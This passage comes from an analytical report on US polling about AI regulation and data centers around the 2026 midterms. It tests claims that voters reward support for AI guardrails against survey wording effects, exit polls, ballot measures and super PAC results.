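|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose guardrails over no regulation | 81% | 85% | 78% | 79% |
| Support required safety tests before release | 76% | 77% | 76% | 75% |
| Support holding AI companies liable for serious harm | 68% | 74% | 67% | 64% |
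| Support lower liability for companies that test voluntarily | 58% | 58% | 59% | 56% |
| Say states should be allowed to set AI rules | 52% | 60% | 45% | 52% |
| Say the same even if the federal government also regulates AI | 49% | 57% | 42% | 47% |

Republicans were almost evenly split on preemption. On the last question, 42% favored letting states regulate alongside the federal government, while 45% wanted federal law to override state law. A Republican candidate in these districts who supported preemption would have disagreed with many voters, but not with a clear majority of Republicans.

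The two testing questions also weaken the case for an electoral penalty. Required tests were more popular, but 58% supported a bill that would leave testing voluntary and protect companies from lawsuits if they passed. A candidate who wanted to avoid mandates could therefore propose that bill and still have majority support.

### Why one-issue questions overstate the effect on votes

In the January 2024 question, AI was the only known difference between the candidates. Real candidates also differ on party, abortion, taxes and much else. A simple model shows what leaving these out does to the result. Suppose a voter supports the pro-regulation candidate whenever

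*r* + *w* × *a* > 0.

Here *r* is how much the voter prefers that candidate on everything except AI, and is negative if the voter prefers the opponent. *w* is the weight the voter puts on AI, and *a* is +1 for a voter who wants regulation and −1 for one who doesn't. A question that mentions only AI sets *r* to zero. The answer then depends only on *a*, and 76% choose the pro-regulation candidate however much or little AI matters to them.

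Suppose *r* varies evenly between −1 and +1, as in a district where the candidates are otherwise tied. If *w* is 0.05, the pro-regulation candidate wins 52.5% of voters who want regulation and 47.5% of the rest. With 76% wanting regulation, the total is 51.3%, a gain of 1.3 points. If *w* is 0.2, the gain is 5.2 points. These weights are illustrative, and the gain would be smaller if most voters were firm partisans, with few near zero. Even so, 1.3 points can decide a toss-up race, so AIPI's argument can be right even if the pro-regulation candidate gets nowhere near 76% of the vote.

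Supporting guardrails gives a candidate an advantage only if the opponent disagrees, and a position this popular is easy to copy.

The question also gave voters a reason to care by telling them that one candidate was worried about large risks, which many might never have learned from an actual campaign. A question can also make an issue seem important by being easy to agree with. In *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, Harbath reported that 81% of voters thought it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. Few people would say that a candidate should have no plan, and the answer doesn't show which plan would win their vote.

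### Experiments that vary more than one trait

Political scientists often use conjoint experiments to deal with this problem. Respondents choose between hypothetical candidates whose party, policies and other traits vary at random. Researchers can then estimate how much changing one trait affects a candidate's chance of being chosen, averaged over many combinations of the others. *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes* argues that such estimates are useful because they reflect how strongly voters feel as well as which side they take. It notes that comparisons with everything else equal "almost never occur" in real elections.

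The Institute for Family Studies ran a simpler experiment in its survey of almost 6,200 people, varying a candidate's party and policy position. Each respondent considered a Democratic or Republican candidate for their district in 2026 who took one of three positions: making AI companies liable for harms to children, limiting state AI laws, or speeding up permits for power plants that serve data centers. Respondents then said whether the position made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate.

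Supporting liability for harms to children helped candidates of both parties. Supporting preemption hurt Republican candidates among both Republican-aligned and Democratic-aligned voters in the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, but not elsewhere. Republican-aligned voters in the most Democratic states favored Republican candidates who supported preemption, which undercuts the institute's own conclusion that "there are absolutely no pro-AI positions that are winners for elected officials."

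Random assignment makes the comparison between positions fair, and including a party label makes it more realistic than AIPI's question. But the institute advised taking people's reports about changing their votes "with a grain of salt." Many who said they were more likely to support their own party's candidate would have done so anyway. Respondents also saw no opponent and no other issue. The institute divided the country into three groups of states only after noticing that Republicans in its focus states differed from those elsewhere, so the red-state result needs to be tested on new data.

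If that result holds, it probably matters most in primaries. Republicans rarely lose general elections in the most Republican states, but primary candidates all belong to the same party, so voters have to choose between them on something other than party.

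## How much voters care, and what the 2026 midterms showed

The candidate polls don't show how much AI affects people's votes, which pollsters call its salience. AIPI at first called AI "less salient" than other issues, and in June 2026 it reported that 74% of likely voters expected AI to become more important. That share was almost unchanged from 73% in January 2024, even though data centers, the large computing facilities that run AI, became a national campaign topic between the two polls. The question evidently doesn't track how much AI matters to voters at any given time.

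### Ways of measuring salience

Estimates of how much voters care about an issue now vary widely with the method used. Open-ended questions, in which people name an issue themselves, show what is already on their minds, but someone may care a good deal about AI and still answer "prices." A list reminds people of issues they might not have thought of, though they still have to pick one.

An issue can much more easily appear important in a rating question, because respondents judge each issue separately and can call all of them important. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey in which 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote. Clear majorities of both parties gave the future of democracy the same rating.

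Pollsters can also ask people whether an issue affected their vote, but this assumes that people know why they voted that way. Election results don't depend on self-reports, though they rarely show the effect of a single issue.

### Doubts before the election

In July 2026, Pew asked 2,779 registered voters which one issue they most wanted to hear their local candidates for Congress talk about. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reported that 29% named an economic issue, 9% government ethics and reform, 7% immigration and 5% healthcare. AI isn't in Pew's published table, which lists only answers that at least 4% of voters gave. Wanting to hear about an issue isn't quite the same as voting based on it, but an issue that decides many people's votes should also be one that many want to hear about.

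Alec Tyson, lead pollster at Ipsos Public Affairs, saw the same pattern in his firm's polling. More than 60% of both Republicans and Democrats wanted government regulation of AI and slower development. But when Ipsos asked people what was on their minds, Tyson said, "AI and data centers aren't rising to the top of the list." His comments appeared in a Verge article that techyes reposted as *Ai midterm elections data centers jobs*.

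Senior congressional staff were skeptical too. In a spring 2026 survey, only 6% of them put AI or data centers among voters' top three issues. This is secondhand evidence about voters, but it matters for AIPI's strategy because staff who think voters don't care about AI are unlikely to warn their bosses against ignoring it.

Just before the election, commentators seized on an NBC News poll from October in which 3% of voters called AI data centers the most important issue facing the country. Christian Britschgi of Reason, a libertarian magazine, replied that 3% was still a big change from 2024, when, he thought, no one would have given that answer. He is probably right that the share has grown. AIPI's forecast that AI would matter more to voters has held up better than any claim that it was already a leading issue.

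### What voters said in November

In the NBC News exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centers were a crucial or major influence on their vote for Congress. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) breaks this down into 23% who said "crucial" and 33% who said "major." Far more voters gave one of those answers for government corruption (90%), the cost of living (89%), the war in Iran (74%) and immigration enforcement (73%). Since voters could call every issue a major influence, the ranking is more informative than the 56%.

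CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) likewise reported that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue. The two networks have long shared an exit poll, so this is probably not independent confirmation.

The AP Voter Poll is a better check. It surveyed about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). About one in four called AI data centers "crucial," close to NBC's 23%. Asked for the most important issue facing the country, about four in ten voters chose the economy and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, PBS News reported.

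The polling firm TrueDot tested how much the wording of such questions matters. On October 29 it surveyed 1,952 registered voters, split at random into two groups. It asked the first group how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some." It asked the second group whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and then asked only those who said yes how much. In the second group, 33% reported any influence.

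The 24-point gap is far too large to be chance, since the margin of error on a difference between groups of this size is about ±4 points before allowing for weighting. OpenAI paid for the survey and had an interest in data centers looking unimportant, but random assignment makes the effect of the wording hard to dismiss. The 56% came from a question similar to the version that produced TrueDot's higher figure, so it probably overstates how many votes the issue influenced.

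The lowest figure came from Cygnal, a Republican polling firm. Its founder, Brent Buchanan, said AI was "literally the bottom option" among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%, according to Mills (2026) in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. But when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, voters placed AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. Many people who didn't vote based on AI would apparently still welcome action on it.

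| What people were asked, 2026 | Poll | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name one issue for candidates to discuss | Pew, July | AI below 4% | Daniller and colleagues |
| Most important issue facing the country | NBC News, October | 3% | Reason |
| Most important issue in their vote, from 15 | TrueDot, October | 3%, ranked 14th | Lundry |
| What drove their vote | Cygnal, after the election | 1% | Mills |
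| Was it a "crucial" factor? | AP Voter Poll, November | about 25% | Lundry |
| Did it influence their vote at all? | TrueDot, October | 33% | Lundry |
| Was it a crucial or major factor? | NBC News exit poll, November | 56% | Lundry |
| Will AI become more important? | AI Policy Institute, June | 74% | AI Policy Institute |

Even 3% could decide a close race, though it would not explain a landslide. Suppose that 3% of voters chose a candidate entirely because of data centers, that all of them opposed the facilities, and that half would otherwise have voted for the other candidate. The candidate against data centers would gain 1.5 points and the opponent would lose 1.5, moving the margin by 3 points. This estimate is generous, since some of these voters would have had other reasons for their choice.

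### Ballot measures and candidates

Voters rejected data centers almost everywhere they had a direct say. Lundry, who tracked the local measures, counted 47 in ten states, and the side favoring restrictions won 46. Mills gives the count as 40 of 41, evidently because trackers differed over which measures to include.

Across Lundry's 47 measures, the restrictive side won 73% of roughly 260,000 votes. Measures usually reach the ballot where people are already fighting over a project, so these communities were not typical. Support for restriction was also higher when the proposal was concrete, averaging 79% in votes on specific projects and 51% on measures that set general planning procedures without mentioning data centers. AIPI's preferred rules may therefore draw less support, since they are closer to general procedures than to decisions about a nearby building.

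Candidates who campaigned against data centers also won some notable races. In Ohio, Democrat Sherrod Brown spent millions on summer ads calling Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers," according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026). Brown won by about five points, and CBS News (2026) found that Ohio voters who opposed data centers in their community backed him. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reported that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centers took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans.

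But Democrats did well in general that night, including candidates who said little about data centers. Reason cited an analysis of advertising in which Democrats who featured data centers tended to do worse than those who didn't. Britschgi attributes this to Republicans having turned against data centers too, which left Democrats with less of a contrast to draw. Campaigns may also have used these ads more in difficult races. Neither explanation has been tested, so the comparison doesn't show that the ads backfired, but it doesn't support the claim that they worked either.

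### Did voters punish supporters of faster AI?

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) seems to provide the most direct evidence for AIPI's electoral argument. Newsweek had scored every member of Congress from 1 ("AI Skeptic") to 5 ("AI Booster") using votes and public statements. By the day after the election, 15 House Republicans had lost their seats, and 13 of them were boosters.

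This number means little without the share of boosters among all House Republicans, which Newsweek's article doesn't give. If half were boosters, 15 Republicans picked at random would include 13 or more boosters only about 0.4% of the time. If 70% were boosters, it would happen about 13% of the time, and if 80% were, about 40%. Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 on data centers, which is on the booster side of the scale, so a high share is quite possible.

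The defeated members weren't a random selection, either. *National Pre-election Study (2026)*, a survey of 3,915 likely voters in the last days of October, found Democratic House candidates ahead 53% to 44%. Republicans had won the national House vote by almost 3 points in 2024, so the poll implied a swing of about 12 points. A swing that large would threaten most Republicans who had won by less than 12 points, whatever they thought of AI. A fair test would compare AI boosters and skeptics from the same party in equally competitive seats, which Newsweek did not do.

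The Senate count is even weaker. Newsweek wrote that two of the five defeated Republican incumbents had booster scores and called this 60%. It reached that figure by adding Darline Graham of South Carolina because of the donations she had received.

One House race did pit the two sides of the AI debate against each other. In Colorado's 8th district, the Democrat Manny Rutinel unseated Gabe Evans, one of Newsweek's 13 boosters. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) describes Rutinel as the sponsor of the nation's first comprehensive AI bill. One would expect this result if AIPI's argument is right, but also in a competitive district during a Democratic wave.

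### The AI industry's super PACs

Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Those focused on AI spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Leading the Future, whose donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light regulation and federal preemption of state AI rules. Public First (not the pollster of the same name) has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards.

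Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Graham, more than the network spent on any other competitive general-election race. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline." Most of the network's other general-election money went to safe seats, where a win is weak evidence of what voters think of AI.

In Fortune's tally of the closest races, most of the Republicans supported by either network lost, though Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. If voters had been punishing opposition to AI rules, the Republicans backed by Public First should have done better than those backed by its rival. The tally suggests that being Republican hurt these candidates more than their donors did.

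The spending also produced little public debate about AI. Curi reported that the two networks' television and digital ads largely avoided the subject. Their strategists seem to have thought other issues would sway more voters.

The networks' biggest fight was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's main AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

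### Is anger at data centers support for AI rules?

A voter who opposes a data center because of noise or electricity prices might have no opinion on safety rules for AI developers. In TrueDot's survey, the leading worry about data centers was higher electricity bills (23%), followed by harms from AI itself (15%), strain on the power grid (15%) and water use (13%). When University of Massachusetts researchers asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment and 15% mentioned quality of life (*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, Talking Points Memo, 2026).

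Opposition to data centers also grows as they get closer to home. In a Stockton University poll described by Lundry, New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centers nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town. Much of this opposition is about where the buildings go, an issue that rules for AI developers don't raise.

Still, the two subjects overlap. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* calls data centers a "convenient proxy" for larger debates, including resentment of technology billionaires. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said voters felt that "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control" but weren't angry about any specific thing AI was doing. That unease could turn into support for AI rules if politicians connected the two.

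In AIPI's June 2026 survey, 57% of respondents initially supported a ban on data centers in their area. Support fell by about a third, to 38%, once AIPI offered guardrails. This suggests that some people want a local ban mainly because nobody has offered them another way to control AI.

The result is hard to interpret because the guardrails package included job protections, which may have won over more people than the safety standards did. AIPI would have needed to test the two separately to find out. Adding an attractive alternative also tends to draw support away from almost any proposal. Many respondents accepted the package even though it did nothing about electricity bills, so either bills weren't their main concern or they were responding to a generally reassuring offer. The experiment shows that opposition to data centers is less firm than the ballot measures suggest, but it doesn't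 establish that the opponents were really asking for regulation of advanced AI.

### Which party gains

AIPI argues that neither party owns AI as an issue, and Pew's findings in July 2026 strongly support this. Asked which party they agreed with on AI policy, 22% of adults chose the Democrats, 23% the Republicans and 51% neither. Of the other 11 subjects in the survey, the budget deficit had the highest share choosing neither, at 33%.

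Data centers are a different matter, because opposition to them is bipartisan but uneven:

| Opposed to a data center nearby, 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Massachusetts, August | 76% | 52% | 24 |
| CBS News exit poll, November | 87% | 62% | 25 |

A July poll for Politico produced lower figures but a similar gap. According to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*, 53% of Kamala Harris voters opposed a data center within three miles of their home, compared with 33% of Trump voters. These gaps are wider than any AIPI found in June on rules for AI developers.

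Politicians differ in the same way. On Newsweek's scorecard, Republicans and Democrats in Congress had similar average positions on safety, jobs, regulation and national security. They clearly differed only on data centers, where Democrats averaged 1.97 and Republicans 3.64.

Trump has probably deepened the division by promoting data centers. E&E News' *What do people know about data centers* reports that 49% of Harris voters favored a plan to build more of them when pollsters didn't name him, but 28% did when pollsters described it as Trump's push to develop AI. Among undecided voters, support dropped from 36% to 15%. Opposition also grew over the year, from 49% to 61% in Annenberg polls cited in PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*.

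After the election, Climate Power, an environmental advocacy group, publicized an exit poll it had commissioned from Hart Research. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reported that Democrats had a 21-point advantage among battleground voters on AI data centers. Climate Power has an interest in persuading Democrats to keep fighting data centers, so the exact figure deserves caution. Voters who have just backed a party also tend to prefer it on most issues, and Democrats had led by 9 points in the national survey before the election. But the lead is large enough that Democrats probably had some advantage on this issue even after allowing for the sponsor's interest and voters' general party preference.

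The Pew and Hart results can both be right, since voters may trust neither party on AI policy as a whole but still think Democrats are more likely to stop a data center. The issue may have done Republican candidates limited immediate harm, since CBS News found that most Republicans opposed a local data center and still voted overwhelmingly for their party's candidates. The larger risk for AIPI is that voters come to see all AI regulation as part of the Democrats' campaign against data centers, which would make Republican support for safety rules harder to keep.
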